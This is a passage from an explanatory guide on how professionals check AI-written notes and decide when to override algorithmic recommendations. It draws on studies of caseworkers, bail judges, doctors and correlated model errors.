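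Whether anyone checks the note also affects how fair the process seems. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran an experiment with carers in England. Each carer read about a social care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings were much lower on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. When the social worker did check, the carers rated the process higher than with handwritten notes on some points, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy. However, the carers were told only that a check took place, not how long or thorough it was.

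### Checking at once or days later

On the day of the meeting, the professional still remembers tone, gestures and what was left unresolved, so she can often spot an invented statement without playing the recording. A few days and a dozen meetings later, she may have only a general impression. She might then fill the gaps with what she reads in the draft and believe she remembers it.

No study seems to have directly compared checking notes early with checking them late, but there are signs that memory is a problem. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* mentions clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit. Writing a note by hand may help people remember a meeting. If so, people who use a scribe have even more reason to check early.

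A note can still be checked against the recording later, but this takes longer, and the recording may be gone. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal charity, warns that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, gives her example of a parent who tells the family court, "I didn't say that". Without the audio, the court may be unable to tell whether the parent or the note is right. Lefley points out that a parent could also dispute an accurate note, knowing that the audio is gone.

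Keeping every recording for years would put people's privacy at risk, because the recordings hold some of their most private conversations. A sensible minimum is to show the person the note while the audio still exists, and to keep the audio if they dispute anything.

### When checking uses up the time saved

The figures in this example are illustrative. A social worker comes back from a one-hour home visit. Writing it up herself would take 60 minutes. Tidying and filing an AI draft would take 10, so the draft saves her 50 minutes, not counting the time spent checking it.

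| How she checks the draft | Minutes needed | Minutes still saved |
|---|---|---|
| Skims it for glaring errors | 2 | 48 |
| Checks names, dates, risks and quotations, and looks for gaps | 20 | 30 |
| Checks every line, replaying passages where needed | 40 | 10 |
| Replays the whole recording and corrects as she goes | 70 | −20 |

The draft saves no time if checking it takes 50 minutes. The time available for checking is the time it takes to write the note by hand minus the time it takes to tidy the draft. A full check takes 40 minutes, so it still saves 10. For a routine visit, the 20-minute check may be enough. If the note might end up in court, she should do the full check even if it takes longer than writing the note herself.

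Short meetings leave much less time for checking than long assessments do. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, cite an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters in which AI scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. A doctor who spends three minutes more on checking than the doctors in that evaluation did loses the whole saving. A pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up a long assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). That would leave two and a half hours for a thorough check, unless the 1.5 hours already included one.

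A manager might measure the time saved while staff are skimming, and then assign more cases because of it. In the example, she would measure a saving of 48 minutes per visit. Once new cases fill those minutes, a social worker who wants to do the 40-minute check has to do it in her own time. Parker argues that employers should protect part of the saved time for review. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that some other areas had used the saved time to give social workers more cases, but that his council had decided against it because its staff were already too busy.

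### Advice and care plans

Written advice has to be checked against a different source, because there is no meeting to compare it with. Peterborough's council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered more than 1,200 questions from staff. If a care worker asks a tool like this whether a client qualifies for a stairlift, she can't check the answer from her memory of the client. She needs to read the rule it is based on, including any exceptions. If the tool gives no source, she can look up the rule or ask a colleague who knows it. That may take most of the 15 minutes that Hey Geraldine is supposed to save each time, so it makes sense when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

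A care plan has to be accurate and suit the person. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of staff to review any AI-written plan for accuracy, and cautions that there is little evidence so far that AI can write truly personalised plans. A plan could get the diagnosis, medicines and mobility aids right but still be general enough to suit any 80-year-old with the same conditions. One quick test is to cover the name and ask whether a colleague who knows the client would recognise her from the plan.

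## Deciding when to override an output

A professional may check an output and disagree with it. Before overriding it, she needs some idea of how often she would have to be right for her overrides to help.

### What overrides do to accuracy

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a family, and is right in 85 of 100 cases. A professional overrides it in 10 of the 100. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. If 6 of her overrides correct errors, the other 4 introduce them, and accuracy rises to 87%. If only 3 correct errors, the other 7 introduce them, and accuracy falls to 81%.

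She breaks even if 5 of her 10 overrides are right. Only 15 of the 100 outputs are wrong, so 10 cases picked at random would include one or two wrong ones on average. With only 3 right, she finds the tool's mistakes at twice the rate of chance but still makes the results worse. She might do better by overriding fewer outputs. If her 3 right overrides were among the 4 cases she felt surest about, and she had left the other 6 alone, accuracy would have risen to 87%.

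The more accurate the tool, the harder it is to improve results by overriding it. If the tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a professional who overrides it 10 times has to catch all five of its mistakes just to correct as many errors as she introduces. It is even harder with three or more options, because she can replace one wrong answer with another.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

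These sums give all mistakes equal weight, which few professionals would accept. Suppose that missing a harm is five times as bad as intervening needlessly. If a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1 and the chance of harm is p, leaving the family alone has an average loss of 5p, and intervening has an average loss of 1 − p. Intervening is better when 5p is greater than 1 − p, which means when the chance of harm exceeds one in six, or about 17%.

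This can justify overrides that usually turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the tool advises no action for ten families, each with a 20% chance of harm, and the caseworker investigates all ten. On average, she finds two children in danger and makes eight needless visits. Accuracy falls from 85 to 79, but the combined severity of the errors falls from 10 to 8. A manager who counted only correct overrides would see two out of ten and tell her to stop.

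Overriding in the other direction takes much more confidence. To close a case that the tool advised investigating, she should be more than five-sixths sure that the child is safe.

The organisation should decide how much worse it is to miss harm than to investigate a family needlessly, because caseworkers who each decided this for themselves would treat the same family differently. Caseworkers also need to know whether the tool's cutoff already reflects that decision. If the tool advises an investigation whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in six, it already gives missed harm more weight, and a caseworker who adds her own margin of caution counts that weight twice.

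### Overrides at the Swedish employment service

How well people override a tool is hard to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed it. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) found a way to estimate this at the Swedish Public Employment Service.

The service's tool predicts whether an unemployed person will find work within six months. It recommends searching independently or joining a programme, which can mean coaching or something more intensive, such as training. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, talks to the jobseeker and decides. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing who will take the meeting, so which caseworker they get is effectively random, and one caseworker's clients are much like another's. Some caseworkers left nearly everyone to search alone, so Rambjer could use their clients' outcomes to estimate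 how other caseworkers' clients would have done without a programme.

The data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. On average, caseworkers overrode the tool in 13.5% of cases.

Rambjer measured whether help went to those who needed it most by looking at the people who did not get it. If caseworkers choose well, the people they leave to search alone should mostly be those who can find a job without help. Caseworkers sent about 13% of jobseekers to programmes, while the tool would have sent 9%. Removing more of the weakest jobseekers should have raised the employment rate among those left, but it stayed at about 56.5%. Caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than if they had strictly followed the tool's ranking to fill the same share of programme places, and only 20% of them beat the tool.

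The tool classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on data about postcodes because the service had little reliable information about individuals. In 2023 the service replaced it with a version that gets about 75% right, so caseworkers now have to be more accurate to outperform the tool.

Managers had also made the old tool worse. They added cutoffs that made people more likely to get a programme the longer they had been unemployed, which reduced the tool's advantage over random assignment from 2.8 points to 1.8. Only about 5% of caseworkers did better than the original ranking.

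### Different aims and the limits of prediction

Bad predictions probably explain only part of the 1.3-point loss. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance, the coaching programme. Rambjer checked what share of the people caseworkers left to search alone had full-time work within six months, and compared it with an estimated average of 55.6% for all jobseekers.

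| Recorded reason | Employment rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on the board of a company | 17.5 points lower |
| Declines the programme | 32 points lower |

When caseworkers said that someone was likely to find work, they were right more often than random guessing would be. The comparison is rough, because people who got this recommendation had usually been unemployed for longer than average. Still, it suggests that bad predictions don't explain the whole loss, since these overrides should otherwise have turned out badly.

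The last three reasons concern eligibility and the jobseeker's wishes rather than predictions about work. The service's guidelines exclude company board members and people who already get help elsewhere. Caseworkers are also supposed to consider what the jobseeker wants, although they can insist on a programme. A caseworker who excuses a reluctant jobseeker from a programme may know that he will struggle to find work. Her decision counts as a loss on the measure of need, even though she didn't misjudge his prospects.

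Caseworkers may also have wanted to help the people who would gain most, who are not always the people in greatest need. Suppose a programme has one place left and a tool predicts need perfectly. Anna has a 10% chance of finding work alone and a 15% chance with the programme. Björn has a 40% chance alone and a 65% chance with it. The tool correctly ranks Anna as needier, so she gets the place and gains 5 percentage points, while Björn would have gained 25. An agency could reasonably choose either, depending on whether it cares more about need or total employment, and even a perfect prediction of need doesn't settle that choice.

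Rambjer shows that ranking people by need also maximises employment only if the programme helps people less the better their chances are without it. The Swedish service aims both to prioritise people at risk of long-term unemployment and to raise overall employment, so a caseworker could in principle improve on a perfect predictor of need by spotting people like Björn.

On average, the overrides don't seem to have improved employment. Going from no overrides to the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 points. The effect within twelve months was unclear. Some programmes may take more than a year to help, and Rambjer could not follow people for long enough to find out.

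### What the best bail judges did

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), whose method Rambjer borrowed, studies bail judges in an American city. The judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Differing aims are a less likely explanation here, because the law allows the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A tool scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention.

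Judges overrode 12% of an algorithmic tool's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a study by Angelova and her co-authors. A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

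By that comparison, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. Hiring shows a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, for similar-looking defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges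 also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little.

The best judges' decisions also changed little after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while out on bail. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, but the less accurate judges responded by detaining more people, including low-risk ones. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, with no detectable change in misconduct among the people they released.

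The researchers themselves call this evidence suggestive. A judge who starts asking about drug use won't necessarily join the top 10%. But most of the judges had information that the tool lacked, and that information made many of them less accurate, so extra information is not enough on its own.

### Stricter and more lenient overrides in parole

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports better results for parole officers in Georgia. A tool scored people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. The study examined 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision for 941.

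Stricter overrides were associated with 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less reoffending, measured as new arrests within three years. Lenient overrides made no clear difference. If that is right, officers saved supervision time through lenient overrides with little or no harm to public safety.

This evidence is weaker than that from Sweden or the bail courts. Assamidanov and Powell say parolees were assigned to officers at random, but they mainly compare people who got an override with people who didn't, and officers chose who got one. They argue that officers picked riskier people for stricter supervision, which would make the true benefit larger than their estimate. Their figures don't clearly show that these people were riskier. People who got stricter supervision had more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer felony arrests overall. The researchers adjusted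 for these differences, but not for anything officers knew that wasn't in the data.

Even if stricter overrides did reduce reoffending, this may be because closer supervision works, not because the officers predicted reoffending better than the tool. In that case, closer supervision might have worked just as well for people whose officers followed the recommendation, and the department could gain more by lowering the tool's cutoffs than by relying on overrides.

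### When staff and tool did better together

The Colorado child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence that staff can add something to a tool. Fewer children were hospitalised with injuries when teams could see the tool's scores. Teams with scores became better at choosing which families to visit, though they did not investigate more of them.

The tool gave a score but no recommendation, so strictly speaking there was nothing to override. The closest thing to an override was a decision not to investigate a child with the top score of 20. When teams couldn't see the scores, the children they passed over in this way later averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm on a combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment. Children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 above those who did not. When teams could see the scores, the average for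 the children they passed over was only 0.1. The numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams had better reasons for setting aside a high score when they knew about it.

Nearly all the benefit of the score came in complicated cases, meaning those in which the notes mentioned uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital.

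Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that children it would have left alone would have been no worse off without a visit. Staff using the tool still did slightly better at reducing harm, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The clearer difference was that the tool alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to their children.

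The results from Colorado and from the bail courts do not really conflict. The Colorado trial showed that staff did better with a tool than without one. The bail study compared judges who had a tool with the tool alone, a comparison for which the trial offers only an estimate. The studies also measured performance differently. Rambjer, like Angelova and her co-authors, judged people largely on the outcome that the tool was built to predict, which gives the tool an advantage. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which the tool did not try to predict.

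### What seems to make the difference

The best-supported reason to override an output is private information, meaning relevant facts that the tool doesn't have. Colorado's teams had all the details of the new allegation, and they had learned in training that the tool didn't. The best judges seem to have relied on such facts too. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and others, in which a tool's predictions improved diagnoses on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

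Without an agreed aim, nobody can say whether an override was a mistake. Swedish caseworkers had at least two aims to balance, along with eligibility rules and the jobseeker's wishes. Colorado's teams had a legal test to apply. But a clear aim doesn't make people good at achieving it. The bail judges had a clear aim, and most of them still did worse than the tool.

Feedback on results is a plausible third factor, but none of these studies tested it. A Swedish caseworker seldom learns how her decision turned out, because a local office takes over anyone who joins a programme, and someone who returns after six months will probably see a different caseworker. A bail judge may hear that someone she released has been arrested again, but she can never learn whether someone she detained would have behaved if released. Parole officers are better placed to see how their decisions turn out, because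 they go on supervising the same people. Neither the best judges nor the best Swedish caseworkers had more experience than their colleagues, as one would expect if people learn little about their own mistakes from years of work without feedback.

### Good grounds for an override

A professional has good grounds to override an output when she can name a fact that the tool lacked or had wrong and that is strong enough to change the decision. She also has good grounds when the law or an agreed aim requires a different decision regardless of the prediction, for example when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child who has no record.

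Some arithmetic shows how strong the fact has to be. Suppose a tool puts a family's chance of harm at 5%, and the caseworker should investigate if the chance exceeds one in six. Of 400 families with this estimate, 20 will come to harm and 380 won't. Now suppose she learns something that is true of 8 of the 20 and 38 of the 380. Of the 46 families it applies to, 8 will come to harm, which is just over one in six. The fact was four times as common among families who came to harm, which was barely enough to justify investigating.

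No caseworker knows such figures exactly, but she can ask herself how often she sees the same thing in families that turn out to be fine. She will rarely have seen a six-year-old left alone at night in those families, so that is stronger evidence of danger than an untidy flat, where plenty of safe children live.

Facts the tool has already used are poor grounds for overriding its output, and so are vague impressions. A professional should be especially wary of overriding in the weeks after a case that went badly wrong. She can check her reasoning by asking whether she would have overridden the same output, for the same reason, a month earlier or for a client of a different background.

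### How much discretion to allow

There is a good case for simply following the tool. Most of the judges and Swedish caseworkers made results worse by overriding their tools, even though the Swedish tool was weak. A professional can't tell from her experience that she is an exception. Uneven overriding can also be unfair. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges varied in how far they followed a tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended lenient bail, the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores widened.

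But a rule of strict adherence would have stopped the best judges from improving on the tool, and it would have stopped screeners in Allegheny County from acting on what they saw in the files when faulty queries lowered the scores. Strict adherence can also preserve unfairness in the tool. The Swedish tool recommended programmes to 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden, a gap that Rambjer considers much larger than their job prospects justified. After caseworkers' overrides, the figures were 15% and 13%. That was fairer on Rambjer's measure, but the overrides reduced employment among the Swedish-born and had no detectable effect on employment among immigrants.

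People can also follow a tool for bad reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model of a related problem, in which a recommendation becomes the default and people are reluctant to depart from it. A doctor who fears the consequences of rejecting a recommendation may then follow it even when she has good reason not to.

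The evidence favours following the tool by default and overriding it only when one can name a fact that justifies doing so. This rule would prevent many of the overrides that did harm in the bail courts, but still allow the kind of judgement that seems to have helped in Colorado. Angelova and her co-authors conclude that no single policy suits all judges, because the effect of discretion depends on who has it. An employer could likewise give more freedom to staff whose past overrides have turned out well, but only if someone has kept a record of them.

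### What a recorded reason should contain

The professional should record what the tool recommended, what she decided, and the fact that made the difference. She should include how she learned that fact and whether the tool had it. If she overrode the tool because of a rule, a different aim or the client's wishes, she should note that so nobody later mistakes her decision for a bad prediction. She should also write down what she expects to happen and by when.

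A Swedish caseworker might write: "The tool recommended job search assistance. I let the client search alone because they have a signed contract starting 3 March, which I have seen. The tool has no data on job offers. The client should be off our register by 10 March." This takes about a minute to write, and in March anyone can check whether she was right. "Client seems motivated" is quicker to write, but a colleague can't check it.

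She should write the reason when she makes the decision, before she knows the result. A short list of categories with room for a sentence works better than an empty box. In Sweden, caseworkers gave 86% of their reasons as free text, and Rambjer's study could compare the outcomes of different kinds of override only after each of those reasons had been reviewed by hand. The service also asked for reasons only when staff overrode one type of recommendation, so most overrides had no recorded explanation.

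If staff must explain every override but never have to explain following the tool, agreeing becomes the easy way to finish a case. An employer can reduce this incentive by asking staff for a one-sentence explanation in a random sample of cases where they followed the output.

Records can also show whether overrides lean in one direction. Pretrial officers in the bail courts could recommend overriding the tool in certain situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. They may have had good reasons each time, but a manager who sees a pattern like that should ask whether staff ever look for facts in a defendant's favour.

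## Training and aids for people without technical expertise

A professional can override a wrong output only if she notices the error. Employers can try to make that more likely by training her, or by showing her more alongside the output, such as an explanation, a warning or a second AI's opinion. Many of the experiments on both approaches come from medicine.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

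*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice alongside the usual references. Half of the doctors got advice without errors, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

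Three doctors marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing who had received which advice. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That average covers all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

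The result may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias. Doctors who read an incorrect page in a textbook would presumably do worse too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. Training should teach doctors about machines if they defer to machines in particular, but if they would believe any well-written wrong advice, they need better ways to verify a diagnosis.

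The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It had no untrained group either, so it can't show whether the course reduced the 14-point loss.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources, and found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below its level without AI.

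Knowing the field offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Since accuracy fell this much even among specialists with years of practice, a short course on AI is unlikely to fully protect a newcomer.

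### A traffic light beside the advice

In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) added cues to the screen. They gave 72 doctors, who again had AI training, six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases for every doctor. Half also saw two cues: the model's general accuracy on medical tests, and a rating of the specific advice in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

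The aid seems to help, but the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. The gain is also an average over sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show how much came from catching errors and how much from trusting good advice.

According to the trial's registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it was higher than that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

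Newer models have since replaced all three. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a medical test of 20 models, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with Claude Fable 5.1 and two GPT-6 models close behind. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a light like this also relies on the models being less confident when the advice is wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that chatbots reading X-rays can still be very confident in wrong answers.

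A doctor needs no technical expertise to use a red light that marks AI outputs for a second look. She can check the marked outputs against the patient's history, the test results and her own knowledge. The light is most useful when she has too many outputs to check them all with equal care.

The trial may overstate how well the light would work in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. A model that would never have suggested a particular wrong diagnosis is likely to rate it poorly. In ordinary use, the wrong advice comes from a leading model, and the other models may rate it as plausible for the same reasons that model suggested it. The light could then be green even though the advice is wrong.

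### When two models make the same mistake

A second AI catches an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false statements, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

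p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false statements and the second accepts 5%. Of 1,000 false statements, the first lets through 100. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second lets through only 5 of those 100. If the second errs only where the first does, it lets through 50. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers, it lets through about 21. Each model's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a buyer can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figures how many false statements the pair will let through.

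Choosing a second model from a different family helped surprisingly little when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download. On one measure, which uses the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as how different the models were.

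Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a larger set. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that still holds for today's models, a second AI will have fewer mistakes to catch but will miss a larger share of them.

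They also asked 20 models to rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, so a recruiter who asks a second chatbot about a rejected applicant may get the same misjudgement again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that large language models marking work against set criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

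A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining two models. A cheaper, weaker outside model did no better than the original.

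Even the mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten. Suppose a second AI flags five of the forty statements in a social worker's draft note. She should check those five first, but she still has to check every statement about risk, medicines and who said what. If her manager limits the review to the flagged statements, nobody will look for the errors that both models missed.

### What explanations can do

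Many tools display reasons beside their outputs. Some show feature weights, which list the facts that raised or lowered a score and by how much. A loan officer might see that a customer's existing debt lowered the score by 12 points and a good repayment history raised it by 5. Others give counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result: "If the customer's income had been 300 euros a month higher, the loan would have been approved."

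Both kinds of explanation describe how the tool used the facts, but not whether the facts were right or the rule was fair. They are most useful when they lead the professional to something she can check. If the customer is a roofer and the tool took his income from January, the sentence about income points the loan officer to the problem, and she can check his summer payslips in a minute without knowing anything about the model.

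How much an explanation helps seems to depend a good deal on how easy the AI's answer is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in all. In these studies, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For a nurse checking an AI's warning that a patient may fall, a link to the sentence in the patient's file that mentions a previous fall helps more than a paragraph on why the patient is likely to fall.

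In other cases, explanations may just make an output more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to agree, but there was no sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

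An explanation can also hide the real reason for a recommendation. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had online participants act as hiring managers and choose between pairs of candidates. When a pair included a man and a woman, the supposed AI assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that candidate B would have been recommended with a better education. The software had picked a quality on which the candidate it had not recommended scored lower. The explanation was plausible but false, because the candidate's sex had decided the recommendation.

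Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time, and only 8 of 294 noticed any systematic bias. Explanations didn't significantly change how often they agreed with it. But when participants went back to choosing alone, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the assistant, perhaps because people partly sensed the bias. In both cases the assistant had shifted people's later choices by sex, which an employer would not want from an aid to fair hiring.

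Some of the evidence is encouraging. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature weights. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on judging tutors' feedback, cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. An employer should therefore test a particular explanation on its own staff, using a mix of right and wrong outputs, before assuming that it helps.

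### Deciding first, or having to wait

A designer can make people think before they accept an output, instead of giving them more information. A device that does this is usually called a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis before acting on it. Software may hide an AI's output until the user has entered her own decision, as Allegheny County's hotline software did. It may also delay the output, or prompt the user for a reason the output could be wrong.

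According to *AI Watchdog*, these devices have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least in experiments with one-off decisions. But three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems, who are presumably among those the designers most hoped to help.

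These devices burden the staff who use them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective devices frustrating or cumbersome, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also reports lower usability and satisfaction. A 30-second wait on each of 60 outputs takes half an hour out of a caseworker's day, with no benefit if she spends that time answering email. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests smaller interruptions at critical points, such as an extra click or a disclaimer. These are less of a burden, but someone who sees the same disclaimer 60 times a day will soon dismiss it without reading it.

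So it makes sense to reserve forced pauses for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse, such as closing a child-protection referral. Requiring a first judgement adds less work where the professional has to form one anyway. The main risk is that professionals will defend the view they have already taken, as teams did in Douglas County.

### What useful training would contain

The doctors in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had learned about language models in general. A social worker might take a similar course, hear that AI "can hallucinate", and still not know that her tool tends to drop the word "no" before "thoughts of suicide". She needs to know which mistakes the tool makes in her kind of work and to practise finding them.

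In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts from psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where the AI was likely to be wrong, or at borderline cases where a point mattered. To do that, they wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses and to compare notes with other people doing the same job.

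A practical session could use thirty AI-written notes from the service's own files, with names removed and recordings attached. Six might contain real errors that staff have found, and the rest would be accurate. Each social worker would check the notes in the time she normally has. The trainer would then show her which errors she missed and which correct statements she changed.

The sound notes matter as much as the faulty ones. If every exercise contains an error, people can do well by objecting to everything, and they'll take that habit back to work. The share of faulty notes should also be fairly close to what staff meet in practice, because people used to finding an error in every second note may lose concentration when real errors turn up once a week.

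Feedback should cover the professional's own judgement too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Related research found that people with a more accurate sense of their own ability relied on AI more sensibly. A recruiter could rank past applicants without the tool and then with it, and compare both rankings with how well the people hired did. This comparison leaves out the applicants who were turned away, but it gives her better grounds for confidence than her own impression.

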